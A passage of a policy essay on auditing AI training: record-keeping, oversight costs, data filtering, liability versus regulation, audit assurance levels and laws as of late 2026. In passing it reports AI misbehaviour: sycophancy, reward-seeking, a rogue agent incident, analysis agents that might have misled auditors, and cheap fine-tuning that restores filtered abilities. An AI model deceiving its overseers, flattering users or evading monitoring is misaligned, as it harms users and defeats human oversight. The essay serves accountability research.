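Several developers have published most of what an investigator would ask for. Donaghy and colleagues name OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia as models released with their data and training recipe. Choi and colleagues could test their memory-based checks on Pythia because its developers had published the exact order of its training data, and the first attempt to reproduce the reward-seeking result from OpenAI's o3 used Olmo 3's public checkpoints. But someone who follows one of these recipes will get slightly different weights, and so can't prove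 that the published recipe is the one the developer used.

Open-1B removes that doubt, but its quality suffered. It has 1.6 billion weights and was trained on 400 billion tokens, a tenth as many as the comparable OLMo 2 model, partly because exact repetition was so slow. Its average score on a set of standard tests was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2. Nobody has yet published records this complete for a model that competes with the leading commercial ones. Open-1B shows that complete records are feasible, but not what they would cost for a model a thousand times larger.

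### A model that names its sources

A developer can also try to build the record into the model. In *DEBUGLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave each training dataset a tag and showed the model every example in two forms, one with just the question and answer and one that added a debugging marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. The finished model answers normally, but when a developer adds the marker, it also names a dataset.

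The researchers tried this on two models with 8 billion weights, using four datasets for fine-tuning and a fifth for reinforcement learning. On new questions from the same five sources, the models named the right dataset about 96% of the time on average. They could also distinguish 199 invented authors within one dataset. A developer can also block a dataset by adding its tag to the prompt. When this was tested, the model refused nearly all questions related to that dataset and hardly any others.

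Whether the tags identify causes is less clear. A separate classifier with 1 billion weights, which only learned to sort text by dataset, scored about 98%. When the answer was a single letter, DebugLM did better than methods that compare the text of answers, but it could still use the question. Mo and colleagues take these results as evidence that the model has learned where its knowledge comes from, but they did not remove a dataset and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

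In the pharmacy's case, DebugLM might well name a medical dataset because the customer asked a medical question, even if the assistant had learned from conversations about kitchen renovations to agree with people. The method also has to be part of training from the start, so it can't help with a finished model. Mo and colleagues don't know whether it would work with millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could train a model to give false tags.

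### What happened and what mattered

Suppose the pharmacy's supplier hands over everything on the list, and it is all accurate. The investigator can rule out any suspected cause that wasn't used in training. But if the log contains the forum posts, the contractors' sample conversations and the raters' high scores for agreement, the log won't show which of them made the assistant approve of the customer's plan.

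*PROXAI* (Lazzaro, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) combines records with attribution for this reason. The system uses influence functions or TracIn to find the training examples that most affected a faulty prediction, then uses the records to trace those examples back through each processing step. Attribution narrows down which part of a very large record to check. The result is only as reliable as the attribution, which is often poor for large language models.

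Unlike attribution, records can show what is missing from the training data. Suppose a filter against dangerous medical content removed the pages that warned against stopping blood thinners. No attribution method would score those pages, because they were never in the training data, but a log of what the filter deleted would list them. The investigator could then ask the developer to put the pages back, repeat the training from the last checkpoint before their absence could have mattered, and see whether the assistant warns the customer.

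## Whether early oversight costs less than later reconstruction

A developer has to pay for a log of deleted pages whether or not a customer ever complains. Doing without the log costs nothing until someone has to investigate, and may then cost a great deal. Pre-deployment oversight, with its records, tests and outside review, is the cheaper choice when

c < p(R₀ − R₁) + d

- c is the cost of the oversight.
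- p is the probability that the system will need a retrospective audit.
- R₀ is the cost of that audit without good records, and R₁ is the cost with them.
- d is the harm, in money, that the oversight prevents on average. It includes the cost of repairs that nobody then has to make.

The inequality comes from comparing the expected cost with and without oversight. Without oversight, the expected cost is pR₀ plus the expected harm. With oversight, it is c + pR₁ plus a smaller expected harm, and d is the reduction in expected harm.

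In an invented example, oversight costs $5 million (c), the chance of needing an investigation is 20% (p), and an investigation costs $30 million without good records (R₀) and $5 million with them (R₁). Good records save $25 million per investigation, and a 20% chance of that saving is worth $5 million on average. This exactly covers the cost of oversight, even if the oversight prevents no harm (d = 0).

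The answer changes a lot with p and c. The table shows how much harm, in millions of dollars, the oversight would have to prevent to break even if R₀ and R₁ stay the same.

| Cost of oversight | p = 0.02 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −4 | −11.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0 | −7.5 |
| 20 | 19.5 | 15 | 7.5 |

A negative figure means the savings on investigations alone exceed the programme's cost. A $20 million programme for a system that will almost certainly never need an investigation has to prevent nearly $20 million of harm to break even.

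Pricing records separately from tests and reviews makes sense because records mainly reduce the cost of an investigation, while tests and reviews mainly prevent harm. Suppose records account for $1 million of the $5 million and are enough by themselves to cut the cost of an investigation from $30 million to $5 million. A developer that only keeps records then has an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 5 = $2 million, compared with $6 million for either doing nothing or running the full programme. The tests and reviews cost another $4 million, so they are worth adding only if they prevent at least that much harm.

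Storage is the only part of record-keeping with a fairly clear price. If stored checkpoints saved $25 million per investigation, a figure invented for illustration, a modest set costing $48,000 a year would pay for itself if the yearly chance of an investigation were above about 0.2%. For the fullest set, which costs about $1.9 million a year, the chance would have to be above 7.6%.

The inequality leaves out who pays. The developer pays for oversight, but the pharmacy, its customers and the public bear much of the cost of a fault. If the developer would receive only a quarter of the $5 million saving, it would not spend more than $1.25 million on oversight, even where spending more would bring a net benefit overall. If the total saving is real, this is a reason to require oversight instead of leaving it to the developer.

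R₀ can also be misleading, because some evidence can't be obtained at any price. An investigator without the reward scores might spend $30 million and still not know why the assistant agrees with customers. The harm the assistant continues to do as a result belongs in d.

### What one outside investigation cost

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the July incident at OpenAI, provides the best public figures on the cost of an outside investigation. The three investigators used an estimated $400,000 in API credits for OpenAI's models during their six days at the company. OpenAI provided the credits free, and METR took no payment.

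METR gives no figure for staff costs. At a hypothetical rate of $2,000 a day, the 18 working days on site would come to $36,000, less than a tenth of the computing cost. But this estimate leaves out the time the investigators spent elsewhere writing 91 pages, the time of the nine OpenAI researchers they interviewed in some depth, and everything OpenAI spent on its own inquiry.

The computing bill was high because many of the roughly 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Three people could not read that much text, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote well over a thousand pages. The agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR expects that other errors remain, and it could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled it. The $400,000 therefore bought an analysis less reliable than a careful human reading would have been.

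Gaps in the data prolonged the investigation. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but the investigators returned twice, partly to obtain and analyse a more complete collection of transcripts than the first, which contained about 285. The transcripts also gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not reconstruct with the time and computing available. The investigators had to estimate these times, and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Recording the time of an action when it happens takes almost no effort, so this is a small real example of the gap between R₀ and R₁.

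However, the $400,000 is not a good estimate of either quantity. The investigators had far better records than most outsiders get. They also had an easier question than the pharmacy's investigator, because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. A single complaint about blood thinners would involve much less text, but tracing its cause to the model's training might require several retraining runs, and METR's investigation involved none.

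METR could not have bought this access either. OpenAI invited the investigators, agreed the seven questions with them and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that the report mentions every removal that was important to its conclusions. It also writes that it knew it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure.

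OpenAI concedes in its own report on the incident that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. This is some evidence that earlier action could prevent harm, but nobody has estimated how much an earlier response would have saved.

The companies that train the most capable models have not published the cost of a full programme of records, tests and outside review. There are also no published estimates of how often their released models need a serious investigation, or of what it costs to trace a behaviour to its training without good records. The claim that early oversight is cheaper is therefore an argument about the likely size of these numbers, which nobody has yet measured.

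### Repairs before and after training

Once an investigator has found a cause, someone has to pay to remove it. Retraining without the suspected data is the most thorough repair. For a small model, its price is possible to estimate. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

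6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations

Suppose an H100, a GPU commonly used for training, costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its top speed. One training run then takes about 18,800 GPU-hours and costs about $75,000. A model with ten times as many weights and ten times as much training text would cost about $7.5 million to train. A repair can also come too late for the next model, as it did with GPT-5.5 and the goblins.

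Leaving data out of training takes fewer resources than dealing with it later, if the developer knows what to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. They used a language model to generate a list of key terms, and a program searched every document for them. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. For the rest, a small classifier trained on expert-labelled examples could identify which to remove.

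The classifier used an estimated 0.83% as many arithmetic operations as training. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, which comes to about $11,500 at $4 per GPU-hour. That is an estimated 15% of the GPU time used for training, so the 0.83% figure understates the cost of filtering. A developer who discovers the problem only after training has to pay for the filtering and then for the training again.

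Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the removed topics, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The pharmacy's assistant could likewise repeat bad advice from an outdated leaflet, even if its training data had contained none.

Unlearning aims for a similar result by training a finished model further to remove particular knowledge or abilities. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with a related technique, circuit breaking, which trains a small set of added weights to scramble the model's internal activity on harmful text while preserving it on harmless text. This takes far less compute than retraining, but the original ability often remains in the model. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering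 in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore what such methods removed, using negligible compute. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues resisted up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training.

Even so, an adversary with the weights and suitable data can undo filtering by fine-tuning the model. Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of one such run at about $50. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein properties. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at everything else, and the effect grew with model size. Fine-tuning restored the lost performance for at most about $80, even in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

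These attacks matter less to the pharmacy, because it rents a model whose weights the developer keeps private, and nobody is trying to bring the bad advice back. The pharmacy's problem is that a filter needs a topic to screen for. A developer could filter out posts about stopping blood thinners, but a model can pick up a habit of agreeing with customers from conversations about anything. Engels and Nanda found that dropping training examples may not remove such a trait at all.

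In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried a version of filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). The company noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as this training expanded. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the middle stage of training and security tasks in reinforcement learning (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding tasks.

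| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The figures come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Comparing the last two rows is close to counterfactual retraining, which developers seldom publish for a model of this size. Removing the data lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the rise since K3. The rest of the rise must have come from something Moonshot kept, probably general coding practice. Moonshot started from a finished K3, so the experiment doesn't show what filtering K3's own pretraining data would have achieved.

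Some regulators have gone further and ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from data the company had collected from children without their parents' permission. The advantage of such orders is that nobody needs to show which data influenced which output, only that the data went into the model.

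If a developer deleted a general-purpose model just to deal with a few thousand forum posts, it would lose everything else the model had learned. The regulator would also need lineage records to find other models descended from it. Constantin notes that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

| Measure | What the developer pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering before training | About $11,500 for a small model | Works only for topics the developer thought of |
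| Unlearning | Some further training | The ability may survive and return |
| Retraining without the data | About $75,000 for the same small model, plus the filtering | May have to wait for a later model |
| Deleting the model | The whole value of the model | Does not reach copies that others have downloaded |

Preparation can make a later repair easier even when the developer doesn't want to lose an ability permanently. Maiwald and colleagues describe a method that concentrates knowledge of a sensitive topic in a small part of the weights during training, so that the developer can remove it before release. The developer could then offer the complete model to trusted users and the reduced one to everyone else. But it has to choose the topic before training starts, as with a filter.

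### When safety rules do better than lawsuits

Economists have long studied a similar choice between preventing accidents with safety rules and making people pay for harm afterwards. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984) identified four factors that decide which works better. The last column of the table applies them to large AI developers.

| Factor | Safety rules do better when | Large AI developers |
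|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The authority knows more than the company | The company usually knows more, which favours liability |
| Ability to pay | The harm could exceed what the company owns | They can pay for most single complaints, but perhaps not for a disaster |
| Chance of a lawsuit | Those responsible often escape one | They may often escape, because causes are hard to trace |
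| Administrative cost | Checking in advance is cheap | Nobody knows |

The difficulty of tracing causes strengthens the case for safety rules. If the pharmacy's customer can't show whether the developer, the search company or the pharmacy caused the bad advice, none of the three has much reason to fear a lawsuit. A regulator can check whether the developer kept its rollouts without having to determine who caused the advice.

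The main economic argument against early oversight is its administrative cost. Shavell (2012) illustrates this with restaurants in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. A $2,000 sprinkler system lowers the risk of a fire from 4% to 1%. A fire does $100,000 of harm, so the sprinklers prevent $3,000 of expected harm and are worth having. Checking whether a restaurant has them costs $500.

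Inspecting every restaurant costs $500 each. A court that checks only after a fire spends an average of $5 per restaurant, because 1% of restaurants with sprinklers have fires. Restaurants install sprinklers even when only the court checks, because those without them would face a 4% chance of paying $100,000. Random inspections reduce the cost difference but don't remove it. With a fine of $100,000, inspecting 2% of restaurants would be just enough to make sprinklers worth buying, at an average cost of $10 per restaurant. Courts could have the same effect by examining only half of all fires, at $2.50 per restaurant.

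Shavell assumes that a check costs the same before and after the harm. He acknowledges in a footnote that an accident may destroy evidence, which would reduce the advantage of waiting. In his example, inspecting every restaurant would cost the same as checking only after fires if each check after a fire cost $50,000, a hundred times as much as an inspection.

For AI, the required ratio may be much smaller. If one system in five needs an investigation, waiting loses its advantage once a late check costs five times as much as an early one. Evidence is also easier to lose. Investigators can still find the remains of sprinklers in a burnt-out restaurant, but they can't recover a rollout that nobody saved. But if only one system in a thousand ever needs an investigation, Shavell's argument is hard to counter, and inspecting every system would waste a lot of money.

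Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. Regulators lack perfect information, and the threat of a lawsuit is weaker when the responsible party might escape it or be unable to pay. Combining them has a further advantage for AI systems, because a rule that requires records gives courts something to examine. The rule could be short and apply in advance, while the expensive search for causes would happen only after a complaint.

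Researchers disagree about how much following regulations should protect a company from liability. Shavell argues that a company that complies should still be open to lawsuits. Fire regulations, for example, cover sprinklers and exit signs but may not mention paper decorations near a hot halogen lamp. A court can consider the decorations after a fire, whereas a regulator would spend too much trying to list every such danger. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, focus on the mistakes courts make. Unpredictable judgments discourage companies from doing useful things, so gathering information about risks and setting standards beforehand can be worthwhile. They argue that meeting the standard should sometimes protect a company from liability entirely and sometimes only reduce the penalty.

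Courts will probably make many mistakes about the causes of AI behaviour, which supports Schwartzstein and Shleifer's concern. But regulators would have the same trouble deciding which training practices are safe, so full protection from lawsuits would rest on standards that nobody has good reason to trust yet. A reduced penalty for a developer that kept complete, accurate records seems easier to defend, because those records make court mistakes less likely.

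Liability also has less predictable effects when one company builds on another's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyses what happens when the law makes the model's provider pay for accidents as well as the company that uses the model. Liability encourages both companies to invest in safety, but it also reduces their profits, leaving them less to invest. Either effect can be larger. The provider may also charge more for access to cover its liability, which the pharmacy would then pay for through its monthly bill.

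### Knowing what to look for

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to all early oversight. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. An AI regulator in 2020, for example, would probably not have asked for tests of whether chatbots flatter their users. By the time the harm is obvious, the technology is part of everyday life and changing it is slow and expensive.

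The legal scholar Matthew Scherer, cited in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), argues that an AI system is no harder to direct during development just because it is hard to control once finished. This is true, but it answers only half of the dilemma, because a regulator with the power to change a model during training may still not know what to change.

*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) points out that societies have usually regulated technology after it arrived, with exceptions such as nuclear technology and human cloning. It proposes that regulation should focus on inputs, especially the data a system uses in operation, rather than work backward from the vast range of harmful outputs to their causes. This would spare the regulator from predicting every harm, but it would not help where the cause is something other than data, such as a reward signal that favours agreement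 or a fault in the serving software.

Records address Collingridge's dilemma better than tests do, because a developer can keep records without predicting the fault. OpenAI, for example, saved its reward scores without anticipating the goblin problem. Collingridge recommended early decisions that people can easily correct later. A saved checkpoint allows this, because the developer can return to it and train the model differently.

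Tests and filters depend on someone anticipating the problem. OpenAI's launch tests for the April 2025 update did not measure sycophancy, and O'Brien and colleagues could filter their data only because they had a topic in mind. Record-keeping also involves some guessing, since a log may leave out what an investigator later needs, as Nautiyal's did. A regulator can reduce this risk by requiring that raw data be kept where storage is cheap, as it is for text.

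### Faults that appear only in use

The sampling arithmetic and the three faults at Anthropic show why pre-release tests miss many faults. An opponent of early oversight can argue that companies would do more good by spending the money on monitoring and quick repairs after release.

Oversight can lower expected costs even if its tests miss most faults. Suppose, using the earlier invented figures, that each fault that reaches the public does an average of $40 million of harm. Without oversight, the expected cost is 0.2 × (30 + 40) = $14 million. With oversight that catches one fault in ten, the chance of an investigation falls from 0.2 to 0.18, and the expected cost is 5 + 0.18 × (5 + 40) = $13.1 million.

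| Share of faults that tests catch | Expected cost, including oversight |
|---|---|
| None | $14.0 million |
| One in ten | $13.1 million |
| Half | $9.5 million |

The first row matches the cost of doing nothing because, in the original figures, the savings from records alone were already enough to break even. If the records saved less, or the tests cost more, catching one fault in ten might not be enough.

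The objection does show that early oversight can't replace monitoring. Testers may be unable to find a fault before release if it depends on what customers type, or on an update to the serving software a month later. The way to prepare for such faults is to decide before release what the running system will log and for how long. If tests miss most faults, there will be more investigations, so good records will produce larger savings.

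### Delay

Oversight that delays a release has a cost that doesn't appear in any department's budget. If a new model is worth $10 million a month to its users and developer together, a two-week delay adds about $5 million to c. In the invented example, this doubles the cost to $10 million, and the oversight now has to prevent $5 million of harm to break even. The loss could be much larger for a model that helps doctors or scientists. Developers would not bear all of it because, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer point out for innovation in general, society can gain more from a new product than its maker does.

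Different kinds of oversight delay a release by very different amounts. A developer can save data, rewards and checkpoints while training runs. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took eight weeks. Making that training exactly repeatable would have added roughly a day with NVIDIA's mode, but the software behind Open-1B would have stretched it to more than nine months. A regulator who demanded the slower method would have to show that its benefits justified the delay.

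Outside review is more likely to cause delay, especially if it begins only when the model is finished. Reviewers can start earlier by examining the data and reward signals before training and checkpoints during training. They would still need some time with the finished model, since a late change can introduce a fault. No public data show how long a thorough review of this kind would delay the release of a leading model, or what the delay would cost.

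### False confidence

People may take less care with a system that has passed a review. The pharmacy might skip its own tests, and a doctor might believe the assistant, because an official body has approved the model. If the review missed the assistant's tendency to agree with customers, approval could lead to more harm than no review, which would make d negative in the inequality. The risk is greatest when the result is a single pass or fail that doesn't show what the reviewers examined.

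Keeping companies liable after approval, as Shavell recommends, gives them a reason to keep looking for faults. Reviewers can help by stating what they left out. METR's report lists the questions it didn't cover, estimates how much of the relevant activity was missing from its data, and explains why its AI-assisted analysis might be wrong. A certificate for the pharmacy's model could do the same. If reviewers had tested whether the model helps with cyberattacks but not whether it agrees with customers who want to stop taking their medicine, the pharmacy would know that it had to test the latter itself.

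## Which developers to oversee, and what the oversight would contain

A government that wants records, tests and outside review before release has to decide whether to require them from the pharmacy, the company behind its search tool, the model's developer, or all three. It has good reasons to start with the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

One reason to oversee developers is that there are few of them. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have signed an AI safety accord with the White House (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). A regulator can visit six companies, but not every shop with a chatbot. Many of those chatbots also run on, or descend from, the same few models, so one developer's records can help investigators of thousands of products. The developer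 also holds evidence that nobody else has. For example, the pharmacy can log its assistant's answers, but it never had the raters' scores.

A fixed cost also takes up a smaller share of a larger company's budget. The hypothetical $5 million oversight programme from the cost comparison would take 0.05% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but half the budget of one that spends $10 million.

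These reasons apply to faults that come from a model's training. If the pharmacy's own hidden instruction caused the bad advice, the developer's records could only help rule out other causes.

### Where to draw the line

Industry and government mostly agree that rules should single out the most advanced systems, one of the few concrete proposals they agree on, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. They have not agreed on how to identify those systems.

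The most common test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies above 10²⁶. At the GPU price and speed assumed earlier for retraining, 10²⁵ operations cost about $33 million and 10²⁶ about $330 million. Caputo (2025) explains that compute roughly predicts what a model will be able to do, so regulators can prepare for new abilities and concentrate on the large companies best able to bear the burden. But Caputo also warns that such rules depend on developers continuing to make progress through ever larger pretraining runs. Distillation also weakens the link between compute and ability, because a model can learn from a stronger one's answers for far less than the stronger one cost to train.

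A second test is what the model can do. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This standard rises as models improve, and it covers developers who get good results cheaply. The AI Act similarly defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models and lets the European Commission change the thresholds, whereas SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment, according to the Center for Data Innovation. A capability test can come too late for record-keeping, because a developer can't be sure how capable a model is until after training, when it may already have deleted the early rollouts.

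The third test is based on the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, observe that the main debate has been about whether to regulate AI models or their uses, and propose that frontier laws cover large developers instead. Spending is one way to identify these developers. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in Congress in July 2026 used both spending and compute, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have had to provide transparency and incident reports. Developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have had to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit.

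| Test | When the developer knows that the rules apply | Who could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Developers that get more ability from less compute |
| Model capability | After training | Developers whose models underperform on the tests |
| Company spending | Before training | Small companies with unusually capable models |

Oversight that covers companies rather than individual models suits retrospective audits, because the cause of a problem often carries over from one model to another or lies outside the models. OpenAI's goblin problem carried over to GPT-5.5 partly through reused training examples. Anthropic's three faults in August 2025 were in the software that serves its models, so a rule that applied only when a company released a new model would have missed them.

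A spending threshold also has problems, because companies can influence how they count their spending. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes accounting standards that leave less room for gaming and do not discourage companies from reducing risks. For example, if safety tests counted towards the threshold, a developer just below it would have a reason to run fewer of them. It may be best to use spending to decide who must keep records, since those have to start early, and to use capability to add any developer below the spending threshold whose model turns out to be powerful.

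### What auditors would examine

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, including Ball and Ramakrishnan, propose that outside auditors verify what a company says about safety and security. The auditors would also compare the company's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Not every author endorses every claim in the paper.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk:

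- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- behaviour that nobody intended
- theft of models or data, and tampering with them
- harm that develops between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence

The pharmacy's complaint would probably belong to the second kind, since Brundage and colleagues mention false medical information as an example of a harmful failure. They compared their list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Their list covered all of them except incidents involving other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and incidents that did little harm.

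Auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still give a false picture of the developer. A developer's best-known product may be well controlled while an internal model with wider permissions is not. A model's system prompt, filters or routing may also change a week after the auditor tests it, as happened with Grok's instructions and Anthropic's misdirected requests. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, and again after a new release or a serious incident, while software monitors the live system continuously. An audit's conclusion would expire when the conditions it was based on changed.

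Depending on the audit, auditors could query the model, examine its internals and training processes, review records of computing use and the company's internal decisions, and interview staff. If a company refused access without a good reason, they would draw adverse conclusions, as financial auditors do.

To stay independent, a lead auditor would own no shares in the company, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Fees could not depend on the audit's result. Brundage and colleagues doubt that these rules are enough, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. They want progress by the end of 2026 on ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the audited company. The signatories of the White House accord have instead promised to hire external auditors themselves by 31 December 2026.

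### Four levels of assurance

An audit that takes three weeks can't support the same conclusions as one that takes three years. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit's result.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents |
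| 2, moderate | Months; some internal signals, samples of training logs, part of the training data, interviews | Careless practice; a company's selective use of favourable test results | Faults in whatever the auditors did not sample; secret training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; weights, all training data, detailed logs, the right to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
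| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. Levels 3 and 4 could cost several million dollars a year. The $300,000 figure may be too low for audits that rely heavily on AI agents, since computing alone cost more than that in METR's investigation at OpenAI.

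In January 2026, only level 1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of 2026. If serious investment began soon, they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the companies furthest ahead.

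A level 1 audit would do little for the pharmacy's investigator, because the auditors mostly take the company's word about how it trained the model. A level 2 audit would help trace some causes. If the auditors received a random 5% of the training documents, the sample would include about 50 of 1,000 forum posts, enough for a search to find them. If the company instead gave them a few complete datasets, they could easily miss the one with the contractors' sample conversations. Auditors would have all the training data and detailed logs only at level 3 and above.

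Even then, the auditors may not have kept the evidence they saw. A complaint may arrive two years after the audit, so a law also has to specify what the developer must keep and for how long.

### What went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX

Brundage and colleagues use two Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning from aviation, which has one of the best safety records of any industry. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly. The US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the work to certify the aircraft.

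Brundage and colleagues attribute the disasters to too much self-certification and deference, and to commercial pressure that overrode safety. They conclude that auditors learn more from testing the whole system than from testing its parts, and that auditors should check evidence themselves instead of accepting a company's assurances. They also say that staff who report problems need protection, and that a near miss is often an early warning. OpenAI's sycophantic update shows why testing the whole system matters for AI too, because it combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

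The comparison also shows that good records protect people only if somebody acts on them. Airliners carry flight recorders, and data from the first crash soon pointed investigators towards the software. Regulators nevertheless let the aircraft keep flying, and a second one crashed less than five months after the first.

Other industries usually got strict oversight after a disaster. The United States began requiring approval of medicines before sale after a drug called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation was one exception. Leaders of the American industry supported the federal safety law of 1926 because they thought aircraft would not reach their commercial potential without it.

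### The law in December 2026

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, though models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large AI companies to report their safety standards and catastrophic risks, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). New York's RAISE Act is law but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

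| Law | Records | Testing | Outside review | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation of the training, the tests and the sources of data; a public summary of the training data | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk, including with adversarial tests | No routine audit, but the Commission can evaluate a model; a voluntary code asks for outside evaluators | The Commission can make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
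| SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; incident reports; unredacted copies for five years | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries | Large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part, but need not involve any | None |
| RAISE Act | Much like SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents | Much like SB 53 | No required audit | None |

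The documentation required by the EU's AI Act comes closest to what a retrospective audit needs, because it would tell an investigator where the developer got its data and how it trained the model. But it could mention web forums and human ratings without showing which answers the raters rewarded, and the Act does not explicitly require developers to keep every rollout, score and checkpoint. The fuller documents also go to the authorities on request, not to a pharmacy's customer.

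SB 53 would help an investigator find out what a company had promised. It would help much less in the blood thinner case, because the law focuses on catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Brundage and colleagues found that the two state laws only partly cover unintended behaviour and leave out harms such as emotional dependence.

Both states considered stronger rules. A version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. It would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law close to California's. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed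 it in 2024.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, says in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that before the latest bills in Congress, no law or proposal required a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. An auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own policy would not object if the company had just relaxed that policy.

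The Trump administration regularly uses unspecified criteria to block AI releases, according to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. This may keep a dangerous model off the market, but it does little to help a later investigator, who can't tell what officials tested or found.

The White House accord adds voluntary commitments. Besides hiring an auditor, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments covers keeping training records.

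### Three proposals in Congress

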